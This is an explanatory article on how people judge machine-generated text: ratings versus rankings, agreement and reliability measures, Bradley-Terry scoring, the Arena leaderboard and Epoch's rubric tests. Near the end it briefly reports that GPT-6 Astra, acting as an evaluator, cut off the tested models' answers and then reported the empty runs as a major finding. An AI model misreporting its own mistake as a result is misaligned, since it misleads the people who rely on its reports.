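# Rating versus ranking in human evaluation of generated text

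## Ways to ask a person how good a text is

In human evaluation of generated text, people called annotators judge text that a computer program has written, such as a summary, a translation, a story or a chatbot's answer. Researchers call each piece of text an output and the program a system, and most studies use judgments of outputs to compare systems. Some annotators know the subject of the text well, but many are crowd workers, whom researchers hire through online platforms for short paid tasks and who usually have no training in the subject.

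An annotator can make an absolute judgement, by scoring an output on its own, or a relative judgement, by saying that one output is better or worse than another. The dispute over rating versus ranking is about which kind to ask for, and the answer depends partly on what the researcher wants to do with the data.

### Why people still do the judging

A program can mark a multiple-choice test much more easily than a short story, because two good stories may share hardly a phrase. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that an output shares with a text a person wrote beforehand, so a correct answer in unexpected words scores badly. Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) made this complaint in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* and added that the metrics had repeatedly failed to correlate with human judgement.

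Large language models judge text better than BLEU does. Reiter (2025), in *NLG evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, grants that a careful evaluation with such a model can often predict, to some extent, how useful a text will be in practice. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation and found that 46% of those from 2025 used a language model as judge, while 43% used people. Only 16% checked the model's judgements against human ones. Where researchers did check, the models agreed with people fairly well on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower. People are therefore still needed to judge specific qualities like these and to check the automatic judges.

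Human judgements have three uses. Most studies use them to rank systems, for instance to show that a new summariser beats an old one. The second use is to find out whether a system is good enough. A hospital that plans to give its doctors a summariser needs to know this, and even the best of four systems may not be good enough. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, argue that current methods concentrate on picking the best system and neglect how good that system is. The third use is training. Developers collect large numbers of judgements and train automatic metrics to imitate them, or train the language model itself to write what people prefer.

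### One prompt, four outputs, six methods

Suppose a user asks four systems why leaves change colour in autumn and wants an answer of a sentence or two. (The outputs and all the scores below are fictional.)

- **Output A:** "In autumn trees stop replacing chlorophyll, the green pigment, so the yellow and orange pigments already in the leaf show through. Some trees also make a new red pigment."
- **Output B:** "The green pigment, chlorophyll, breaks down in autumn, and the yellow underneath becomes visible."
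- **Output C:** "As the nights grow cold, frost freezes the green out of each leaf and leaves a blaze of gold behind."
- **Output D:** "Leaf lose chlorophyll in autumn so yellow pigment that is there before can be see."

Texts A and B are correct. C is well written but wrong, and D is correct but badly written. One annotator, who remembers some school biology, judges all four in six ways.

With a **Likert rating**, the annotator gives each text a whole number on a short scale. Here the scale is 1 to 5, and the annotator gives A and B a 5 and C and D a 2. (Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of several such questions, but the literature on generated text uses the name for a single question.) Studies usually ask for separate ratings of several qualities. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which crowd workers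 rated 1,056 stories for relevance, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity, each out of 5.

A **continuous rating** replaces the five steps with a slider from 0 to 100. The same annotator sets A at 93, B at 85, D at 37 and C at 24, so the texts are no longer tied.

A **rubric** is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Here it might give 2 points for saying that the leaf loses chlorophyll, 2 for saying that other pigments then become visible, 2 for containing no false statement, 1 for mentioning the red pigment and 1 for correct English. A earns all 8 points, B earns 7, D earns 6 and C earns 1. In a similar published method, from the same survey of story generation, ten creative writers applied 14 yes-or-no tests to each of 48 stories.

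In a **pairwise comparison**, the annotator sees two outputs and picks the better one. Four outputs make six pairs. The annotator prefers A to each of the others, B to C and D, and D to C. Some studies also allow ties, and this annotator might well have called A and B a tie. Studies commonly report the results as a win rate. For example, BookWorld, which presents a story generator, reports that its stories won 75.36% of comparisons against rival methods.

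In a **full ranking**, the annotator puts all four in order: A, B, D, C. *SurGE* (2025), a benchmark for machine-written surveys of scientific literature, used full rankings in its evaluation. Doctoral researchers in computer science ranked four anonymous surveys on each topic, three by language models and one by a person, once for structure and once for content.

In **best-worst scaling**, the annotator picks only the best and worst texts in a set. If the annotator picks A as best and C as worst from A, B, C and D, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, because A is better than the other three, and B and D are both better than C. Only the order of B and D remains unknown.

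| Method | What the annotator does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 5 | 4 ratings | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Slider, 0 to 100 | 4 settings | 93 | 85 | 24 | 37 |
| Rubric, out of 8 | 20 checks | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Pairwise comparison | 6 choices | 3 wins | 2 wins | 0 wins | 1 win |
| Full ranking | 1 ordering | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 3rd |
| Best-worst scaling | 2 choices | best | no mark | worst | no mark |

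Each row holds one person's judgement for one prompt. A real study collects judgements from several annotators on many prompts and combines them into one score per system. Researchers usually average the scores from ratings, sliders and rubrics. For comparisons, they count wins or fit a model such as Bradley-Terry, which finds the system scores that best explain which systems beat which.

The annotator rated C and D equally, but the rubric put D five points ahead, even though the annotator's opinion had not changed. The rubric gives correct English one point in eight, whereas on the 1 to 5 scale the annotator decided for themselves how much bad grammar should lower the rating. Neither weighting is the true one, but the difference means that two studies can ask the same annotators about the "quality" of the same texts and get different answers.

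The line between absolute and relative judgments is less sharp in practice than the table suggests. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators saw two anonymous responses to the same task together but rated each separately, from 1 to 5 on five qualities. These scores are absolute in form, but each annotator could see the other response while rating. The researchers also collected plain preferences in a separate study of 30 pairs.

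### Ordinal and interval data

Data are ordinal if only the order of the values means anything. They are interval data if equal steps also represent equal differences, as with degrees on a thermometer. The full ranking above is ordinal. A and B are one place apart, as are B and D, but on the slider the first gap is 8 points and the second is 48.

On a rating scale, a 5 is better than a 4 and a 2 is better than a 1, but nobody knows whether the annotator sees those two steps as the same size. Anyone who averages ratings assumes that they are. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers from a ten-year period that used rating and Likert scales to evaluate generated text, and found a number of departures from good practice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, cite a finding from this line of work that 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated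 the numbers as interval data, and only one paper gave a reason for doing so.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that averaging ratings on a 1 to 5 scale can reverse an annotator's real preference, even with an ideal annotator who sees all the steps as equal. They assume that this annotator has an exact opinion of each text and rounds it up to the next whole number. For example, suppose system P's two outputs are worth 81 and 41 on the 0 to 100 slider, and system Q's are worth 79 and 59. Q wins on the slider, with an average of 69 against 61. On the 1 to 5 scale, where each step covers 20 slider points, P's outputs become a 5 and a 3 and Q's become a 4 and a 3, so P wins by 4 to 3.5.

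This can happen only if the two systems are within one step of each other, but a new system is often a small improvement on the last one. A different rounding rule would just move the problem to other parts of the scale.

A slider avoids rounding scores to a few fixed points, but it does not guarantee interval data across people, since one annotator may keep to the range from 0 to 10 and another to the range from 90 to 100. Relative judgements avoid this problem but record only the order of the texts, not the distances between them, so four terrible answers and four excellent ones can produce the same ranking.

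### Agreement

The obvious measure of agreement between two people who judge the same outputs is the percentage of cases in which their judgements match. People who pay no attention will still match some of the time, so researchers prefer measures that correct for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these. *CADS* (2024), a literature review on dialogue summarisation, notes that it works with any number of annotators and any type of data.

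Alpha is one minus the ratio of the disagreement annotators show to the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled at random among the outputs. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement no better than chance gives 0, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

Suppose a second annotator rates the four answers about leaves, giving A a 4, B a 5, C a 1 and D a 3, where the first gave 5, 5, 2 and 2. For interval data, alpha uses squared differences, which here are 1, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. Across all pairs of the eight ratings, whichever outputs they belong to, the average squared difference is about 5.1. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.75/5.1, or 0.85. It is high even though the annotators matched exactly on only one output in four, because their differences are small compared with the spread of the scores.

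Correcting for chance can also produce a low score when annotators mostly agree. Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 20 stories is coherent. Both say yes to 18 and they disagree on the other two, so they agree 90% of the time. But "no" is so rare that randomly shuffling the labels would produce almost as much disagreement, so alpha is slightly below zero. *Frankentext* (2025), a study of stories stitched together from random text fragments, reports raw agreement between 0.67 and 0.97 but low chance-corrected agreement, which it attributes to the lopsided labels.

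Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, doubt that correcting for chance agreement always makes sense. If annotators are conscientious and most outputs deserve a 4, they see no reason why disagreement over whether a rare bad output deserves a 1 or a 2 should greatly lower the whole figure. They recommend reporting several measures together, including plain percentage agreement. This matters because an alpha below 0.67 conventionally marks a study as unreliable, and they cite an average of 0.62 for studies of generated text. Among the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, most of those that reported agreement had values between 0.3 and 0.5.

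### Low agreement, stable system scores

Those discouraging figures describe single outputs, and a researcher who ranks systems does not need the annotators to agree about every output. The researcher needs system scores that would stay the same if the study were repeated with other people and other texts. Split-half reliability estimates this consistency from a single study. The researcher splits the judgements at random into two halves that share no annotators, calculates the system scores in each half, and measures the correlation between the two sets of scores.

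Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, calculated both alpha and split-half reliability on the same data. They used 100 news articles with five summaries of each, four by different systems and one by a person. Sixty crowd workers rated the summaries' coherence from 1 to 7, with three ratings per summary. For split-half reliability, they divided the data so that the halves shared no articles or annotators, and averaged the correlation over 1,000 random splits. Alpha was very low, at 0.22, while split-half reliability was 0.96.

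Averaging explains the gap, because each half of the data holds 150 ratings per system. If a single rating is typically 1.5 points from its system's average, the mean of 150 independent ratings is typically only about 1.5/√150, or 0.12 points, from it. The five averages in the study ran from 3.52 to 5.25, so errors of that size hardly change the order. The real error is somewhat larger because each person judged five summaries from every system, and ratings that reflect the same person's tastes aren't independent. Steen and Markert found in simulations that significance tests that ignore this can report false differences up to eight times as often as they should.

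Even with a correlation of 0.96, the study could not separate every pair of systems. The human summaries averaged 4.33 and one of the systems 4.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. A correlation over five data points looks good if the best and the worst are far apart.

In the other three versions of the experiment, separate groups of crowd workers ranked the summaries for coherence, rated them for repetitiveness, or ranked them for repetitiveness. The results were similar, with alpha between 0.18 and 0.43 and split-half reliability between 0.91 and 0.98.

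How much a low alpha matters therefore depends on the purpose. Someone ranking systems can get more stable results by adding annotators, but training data often has only one or two judgements per output, so annotators' disagreement ends up in the data. Some of that disagreement may be genuine, since readers perceive language differently and annotator training would not make them all like the same story.

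### Validity

Averaging judgements removes errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everybody makes. A study can therefore have excellent agreement and split-half reliability but no validity, meaning that its judgements don't measure what they are claimed to measure.

For example, Output C is smooth and vivid, so an annotator who has forgotten their biology may well rate it "accurate: 5", and so may the next fifty. Elangovan and colleagues draw on psychology to explain this. People tend to believe a statement if it is easy to read, and a good overall impression colours their judgement of each separate quality. The researchers sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used such impressionistic ratings to assess whether answers were factually correct and complete. They recommend breaking a text into single facts and having people check each one,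 which is close to what the rubric did to Output C. This works for factual accuracy, but coherence can't be checked fact by fact.

Loose definitions cause similar problems. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues looked at 64 studies in which people judged hallucinations (content that a model has made up) and found that definitions, terminology and practice varied substantially. Two of those studies could therefore report the same hallucination rate while measuring different things.

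A sincere preference may also mislead. Elangovan and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu to a one-level menu, even though they worked faster and made fewer errors with the one-level menu. Studies that observe whether a text helps someone do a task would reveal this, but they are expensive. Van der Lee and colleagues found three such studies in their sample of 89 papers.

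### How common each method is

Ratings and rankings are the two standard methods, and both were already established around 2010, according to *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a history of the field. Over the following decade, ratings became more common than rankings. Of 58 papers on new summarisation systems from 2017 to 2019 that Steen and Markert examined, 32 used Likert ratings, 10 pairwise comparisons, 9 full rankings and 6 best-worst scaling. *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), a survey by van der Lee and others, found Likert scales in 82 of 147 studies, or 56%. In 2022, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky called comparison an uncommon, "historic" alternative.

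That is no longer so for long texts. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on free-form text, excluding translation and code. Pairwise comparison and Likert ratings each appeared in 22% of the papers, other numeric scales in 21%, and full rankings in only 3%. The most common format, at 26%, was a yes-or-no question, which discussions of rating versus ranking often omit.

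Ratings have a larger lead in a count that covers many more papers. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers for keywords and found Likert ratings in 13.8% of the human evaluations from 2015 and 28.7% of those from 2025. Across all years, ranking and pairwise comparison together accounted for 13.2% and best-worst scaling for 0.8%. These figures are lower bounds because a keyword search misses papers that describe a method in other words. Translation, which has its own evaluation practices, also makes up more than half of the collection, so the hand count is a better guide to how people now judge stories, answers and summaries.

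The surveys also differ on whether human evaluation is in decline. Yang and colleagues found that it fell from 51% of papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while Schmidtová and colleagues found that it has held steady at 34% to 42% since 2018. The two groups counted different papers using different methods, and neither result suggests that human evaluation is about to disappear.

More papers now report how well their annotators agree. Among the 2018 papers with a human evaluation, 12.5% gave a figure for agreement, compared with 46% in Mei and colleagues' sample. But the median study in that sample had three annotators, and no paper had calculated in advance how many judgements it would need. By contrast, Steen and Markert's stable system scores came from sixty people.

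## The case for comparing texts with each other

Most researchers who collect human judgements want to know which of several systems is best. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, call this aim "inherently relative" and contrast it with the usual practice of scoring each text in isolation. An annotator can directly compare texts from systems P and Q and say which is better. With ratings, the researcher has to compare separate scores for P and Q, each with its own errors. This argument applies only when the aim is to rank systems, because a comparison can't show whether even the better system is good enough to use.

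### Why choosing should be easier than scoring

Belz and Kow's second premise, which they find "intuitively convincing", is that people can decide which of two texts is clearer more easily than they can decide whether a text's clarity deserves a 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, explain why. To use a scale properly, an annotator has to hold the same standard from the first text to the last, while a comparison involves only the two texts on the screen. Liang and colleagues analysed 3,608 conversations between Amazon customers and a chatbot, and the customers had given 44% of them the top score of 5. Amazon's team had noticed in its studies that users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them.

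*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people discriminate better when they compare items than when they score them. The study used seven tasks, with 100 crowd workers on each. It randomly assigned workers either to compare items (which circle is larger?) or to give each item a number (how much of the box does this circle fill?). The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which item had received the higher one. If people compared items by silently scoring each and subtracting, the two sets of comparisons would be equally accurate. Workers who compared circles directly were wrong 6% of the time, while the comparisons derived from numbers were wrong 17% of the time, counting a tie as half an error. For the pitch of piano notes, the error rates were 20% and 29%.

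The two tasks closest to judging text showed almost no difference. Workers who compared paragraphs by their number of spelling mistakes were wrong 40% of the time, against 42% for comparisons derived from scores. Advertising slogans have no correct order, so the researchers counted how often workers disagreed, which was 42% of the time with scores and 44% with direct comparisons. The experiment therefore supports the premise strongly for sights and sounds but only weakly for writing.

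The third premise is that a comparison doesn't require annotators to agree on what a 4 means. If one annotator adds a point to everything, both texts rise equally, and the annotator still prefers the same one. Belz and Kow found such differences between annotators in an experiment on short phrases that described pictures. Eight students rated the phrases with an unmarked slider, and the identity of the student explained more of the variation in the clarity scores than the system that had written the phrase. When 28 other students compared the phrases in pairs, the student's identity no longer had a significant effect on clarity. These students also used a slider, to show how strongly they preferred one phrase, but Belz and Kow credit the improvement to the comparison.

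A careful rating study can remove some of this problem too. If every annotator rates every system equally often, the generous annotator's extra point raises every system's average by the same amount. That design can't stop an annotator who spreads scores widely from influencing the averages more than one who gives only 3s and 4s.

Annotators may also agree with each other more when they compare items than when they rate them, as they did for paintings in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) and for image captions in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026).

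### Turning choices into scores

Choices between pairs of texts don't directly give a ranking or measure how far apart two systems are. The psychologist Louis Thurstone solved this problem in 1927 for handwriting samples and children's drawings. His paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that the same observer, shown the same pair twice, may choose differently. Thurstone assumed that each sample has a typical perceived quality, that the quality someone perceives on a given occasion varies around it in a bell curve, and that the observer chooses whichever sample seems better at that moment. This variation rarely reverses the choice when two samples are far apart in quality, but often does when they are close. The percentage of wins therefore shows the size of the gap.

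In symbols, let S be a sample's typical quality, σ the standard deviation of its bell curve, and r the correlation between the variations of the two samples. Then

S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x is the point on a standard bell curve that has the observed percentage of wins below it. For 70% wins, x is 0.52. Thurstone went through five cases with increasingly strong assumptions. In the simplest, r is zero and every σ is the same, so if σ is the unit of measurement the gap is just 1.41 times x.

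The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, follows the same idea with a slightly different curve that is easier to calculate. If systems A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that annotators prefer one side to the other. If they prefer A to B 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85. If they prefer B to C 60% of the time, the gap is ln(6/4), or 0.41. Adding the gaps puts A 1.25 above C, so the formula predicts that A will beat C about 78% of the time. Thurstone's simplest case also gives 78%.

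Nobody has compared A with C yet, so a comparison could show this prediction to be wrong. Thurstone valued being able to test a scale in this way. In *The Measurement of Value*, he called the unit of his scale "frankly subjective" but said that the method provides "formal checks of internal consistency". Averaging ratings provides no such check, because any set of numbers has an average.

Suppose the annotators do compare A with C, and A wins only 55% of the time. With 20 comparisons per pair, a discrepancy this large would occur by chance about one time in five, so it would mean little. With 200 per pair, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and no single set of scores fits the data. A program will still produce scores. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts A first and B just ahead of C. It predicts that A beats B 62% of the time, A beats C 63% of the time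 and B beats C 52% of the time, and each prediction is 8 percentage points from the observed win rate. Readers can't see this poor fit from the scores alone, so a study should also report how well the model fits.

The formula uses only differences between scores. Scores of 1.25, 0.41 and 0 give the same predictions as 101.25, 100.41 and 100, so the researcher has to fix one score arbitrarily, often at zero. The scores therefore can't show whether a system is acceptable or whether A is twice as good as B. Scores from separate studies aren't comparable unless the studies have systems in common.

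A choice also contains less information than a number. Shah and colleagues showed that, under models with bell-curve errors, the error in the final scores shrinks at the same rate for both methods as judgements accumulate. The better method therefore depends mainly on how noisy a single judgement is, and comparing is more accurate only if its judgements are less noisy by a large enough margin. In a test with five workers per method on three of their tasks, comparisons gave much more accurate scores for distances between cities and somewhat more accurate ones for piano notes. Scores for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgement had been almost equally noisy, were about equally accurate. Comparisons put the items in a better order in all three tasks, which is what matters for ranking systems.

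### Best-worst scaling

Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 100 texts make 4,950 pairs. Best-worst scaling collects more comparisons per screen, since an annotator who picks the best and worst of four texts orders five of the six pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, report that 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item are enough in practice. For 100 texts, that is 150 to 200 sets, each judged by several annotators.

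The scoring needs no model. A text's score is the percentage of times annotators chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst, so scores run from −1 to 1. Suppose a text appears in eight sets and ten annotators judge each set, which makes 80 judgements. If they pick it as best 44 times and as worst 12 times, its score is 55% − 15%, or 0.40. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also used eight sets and ten annotators to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases are. Their results were more reliable than those from a 9-point scale with the same total number of annotations.

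The count has two limitations. First, a text that happens to meet strong rivals scores lower than it deserves. Bradley-Terry corrects for this automatically, but with the count, researchers have to mix the sets at random and show each text in several of them. Second, a text that half the annotators love and half hate scores 0, the same as one that nobody ever picks. A score of 0 means only that annotators picked the text as best and as worst equally often in this collection. Like the zero in a Bradley-Terry model, it doesn't mark neutral quality.

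### Where the assumptions fail

Both models place every text on a single scale of quality, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C. People don't always choose this way. Suppose an annotator compares three summaries of a report, two at a time, and picks the better-written one unless the other is clearly more accurate. X is the best written, then Y, then Z. Z is slightly more accurate than Y, and Y is slightly more accurate than X. The annotator chooses X over Y and Y over Z, because those differences in accuracy are too small to notice, but chooses Z over X because Z is clearly more accurate. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

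*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also attributes such cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. They aren't unique to text. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites studies of animal dominance (the earliest from 1939), competitive games and human judgement, and warns that cycles damage the model most when the data are simple wins and losses.

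A group can also produce a cycle when no member does. Suppose a third of annotators prefer the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C and two thirds C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses it to explain inconsistent choices by language models. Bradley-Terry would give the three texts equal scores and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, although every annotator has a clear preference in each pair. Thurstone thought it safe to pool people's judgements only if the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Pairwise choices may not reveal which groups exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that researchers need rankings of three or more texts to recover them.

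More flexible models can represent cycles, for example by giving each text several numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this approach. But if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even a perfect model can't identify the best one. A simpler remedy is to ask about one quality at a time. Thurstone's first requirement was to specify what the observer is comparing, and Belz and Kow asked about clarity and fluency separately.

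Thurstone's simplest case assumes that perceptions of each text vary by the same amount, and he warned against assuming this without a test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three samples, A, B and C, whose bell curves get steadily wider. The gap between B and C is 50% larger than the gap between A and B, but B beats A and C beats B equally often, 71% of the time, because the wider curves make C's advantage harder to see. A chatbot that is very good on some questions and very bad on others could cause the same problem.

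The Bradley-Terry model assumes that choices are independent, so it treats each one as separate evidence that depends only on the quality of the two texts. Results from best-worst scaling violate this assumption, because the five pairs it settles among four texts come from two answers by one person. Thurstone worried that an excellent text could make the one beside it look worse than usual, exaggerating the gap between them, and that a generous mood could raise a rater's opinion of both.

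The order of the answers on the screen matters too. On the website Arena, members of the public vote between the answers of two chat models. In March 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters there favoured the model on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry model. This works for biases that somebody has noticed, the best known of which concern length and style.

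Comparisons can only place all the texts on one scale if they are connected. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never a text from one pair with a text from the other, the data show the gap within each pair but not which pair is better. Shah and colleagues left one of their tasks, judging people's ages from photographs, out when they calculated overall scores because its comparisons weren't connected.

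Scores can be inaccurate even when the comparisons connect all the items. If workers compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the estimated gap between the two ends includes the errors of every link. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, chains did badly, whereas comparing all pairs, or comparing every item with one common reference, did well. But a common reference causes problems if it is far better or worse than the other texts. If A beats the reference 20 times out of 20, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes that result more likely. Researchers then have to impose a limit on the scores, and that limit, rather than the data, determines how far ahead A is.

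### A public ranking by votes

Arena applies this approach on a large scale. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for one before seeing the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model. On 22 November 2026, Arena's main text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

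Arena's scores look like chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss, so the gap between two scores converts directly into a win rate. The last column below gives this conversion for a selection of models.

| Model | Score | How often the leader should beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 51% |
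| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 53% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,481 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 78% |

The leader's advantage over its nearest rivals is tiny. A user who tried the first and fifth models on ten questions would probably not notice which was ahead. Even the last model in the table, more than 200 points behind, should win about one vote in five. And since the scores have no zero, 1,527 means only that voters prefer the leader's answers to those of the other models, not that its answers are good.

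The order at the top is also uncertain. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese round-up from IT之家, reproduces the figures for 9 to 15 November. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, based on 4,273 votes. Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522, plus or minus 5, based on 20,779 votes. Argon's margin was half as large because it had nearly five times as many votes. To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's worst possible rank is one more than the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. Carbon's lower limit was 1,516, and two other models in the published figures had upper limits above that, so its range was first to third.

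The ranking also depends on what people ask for. On the separate leaderboard for building web pages, IT之家 lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,815 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,768, reversing their order for chat, although Claude ran at a higher setting there. According to Arena, Carbon's lead over the second model in the text ranking shrank from 7 points to 1 on software and IT questions, which account for about a third of the votes. A single number per model hides such differences, just as a single score for a summary can hide that it is accurate but badly written. Separate leaderboards help, but each has fewer votes and so wider margins of error. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the web-page ranking, had only 1,215 votes and a margin of error of 21 points.

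Another reason for caution is that Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. That doesn't show that the rankings are biased, but a company that pays for many tests before a release learns what voters like, which may help its next model win votes.

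## The case for scoring each text on its own

A comparison records only which of two texts is better. Researchers who prefer comparisons accept this limit to avoid the problems of a shared scale. Supporters of scoring reply that many decisions depend on how much better a text is and whether it is any good. They add that without this information, even the ranking of the systems can be wrong.

### Many small wins and some disasters

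Suppose systems X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and several annotators score each answer from 1 to 5. X scores 4.2 on 60 of the prompts, but on the other 40 it invents facts and scores 1. Y scores 4.0 on all 100.

If annotators choose the answer with the higher score, X wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gives X a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.41. This is about 70 points on Arena's scale, more than the gap between the first and fifth models in the Arena table. Yet X's mean score is 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 1, or 2.92, while Y's is 4.0.

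Rating and ranking can disagree because a comparison counts as one win whatever the margin. Suppose system X wins slightly more comparisons than system Y, but X wins by 0.2 points each time and Y wins by 3. Ranking then favors X, while Y has the higher average rating. Adding annotators wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because it doesn't come from annotator error.

Even much rarer disasters can matter. If X fails on a fraction p of the prompts, its mean is 4.2 − 3.2p, which drops below 4.0 once p exceeds 6.25%. But X still wins most comparisons until p reaches 50%.

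| Prompts on which X fails | Comparisons X wins | X's mean | Y's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 4.04 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 3.88 | 4.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.92 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.28 | 4.0 |

The mean isn't always the right summary either. A novelist who asks for ten opening lines and keeps the best one loses almost nothing from the bad ones, and may prefer X. A hospital that sends out every summary unread should prefer Y. With scores, the researcher can choose a summary that suits the use, such as the number of answers below some minimum. If the minimum is 2, X has 40 unacceptable answers and Y has none. This count uses only the order of the points on the scale, so the usual objection to averaging ordinal scores doesn't apply to it.

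Annotators comparing two answers could also mark how strongly they prefer one, as they did with Belz and Kow's slider. That would expose X's disasters, but part of the calibration problem would return, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". The researcher still wouldn't know whether the better answer was acceptable.

Real systems can also be very unevenly spaced in quality. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) compared a new tool for judging translations with an older one. Ten bilingual speakers marked the errors in translations by three models and then scored each translation out of 100. The models averaged 95, 69 and 33 with the new tool and 92, 65 and 34 with the old one. A ranking would have put the models in the same order both times, but it wouldn't have shown that the best model made about one error in every two translations while the worst made six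 or seven in each.

The scores were similar although each annotator saw different documents in the two tools, so the distances weren't specific to one set of texts. This is a favourable case, because the same ten people used both tools and the models were far apart. Even the larger of the two averages for each model had a margin of error of 2 to 5 points, so a study of this size couldn't separate two models that differ by a point.

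### Good enough to use

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in October, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model received roughly the background information a new employee would get and had one attempt per task, without human help.

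In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded models' work with the rubrics it would use for human employees. A model's score is the percentage of rubric items its work meets, and 100% means Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. A ranking would have shown them tied for first, but not that both failed to meet Epoch's standard. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

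In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On Epoch's own tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

Someone with only the index might have picked either model and expected it to do well. The index isn't based on people's comparisons of texts, so part of the difference comes from the different tasks, not the choice between rating and ranking. Like Arena's scores, though, it only places models relative to one another. Comparisons on Epoch's tasks would probably have put Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra but couldn't have shown that an employee still needed to correct Fable's work.

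With a fixed standard, evaluators can also tell when a system becomes good enough. Epoch removed one simple task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on its first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Hong and her co-authors warn that meeting 65% of the rubric doesn't mean being 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier items. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models under test too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It reported these failures as a major finding about the models. A rubric might deduct only a few points for that mistake, although it makes the conclusion worthless. The averages are also uncertain because they come from 11 tasks with one attempt at each, so a difference of a few points between models would mean little.

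"Good enough" also depends on the chosen standard. In the November test, two Claude models reached a contractor's level when they analysed a data centre, but no model reached the level Epoch expects of employees.

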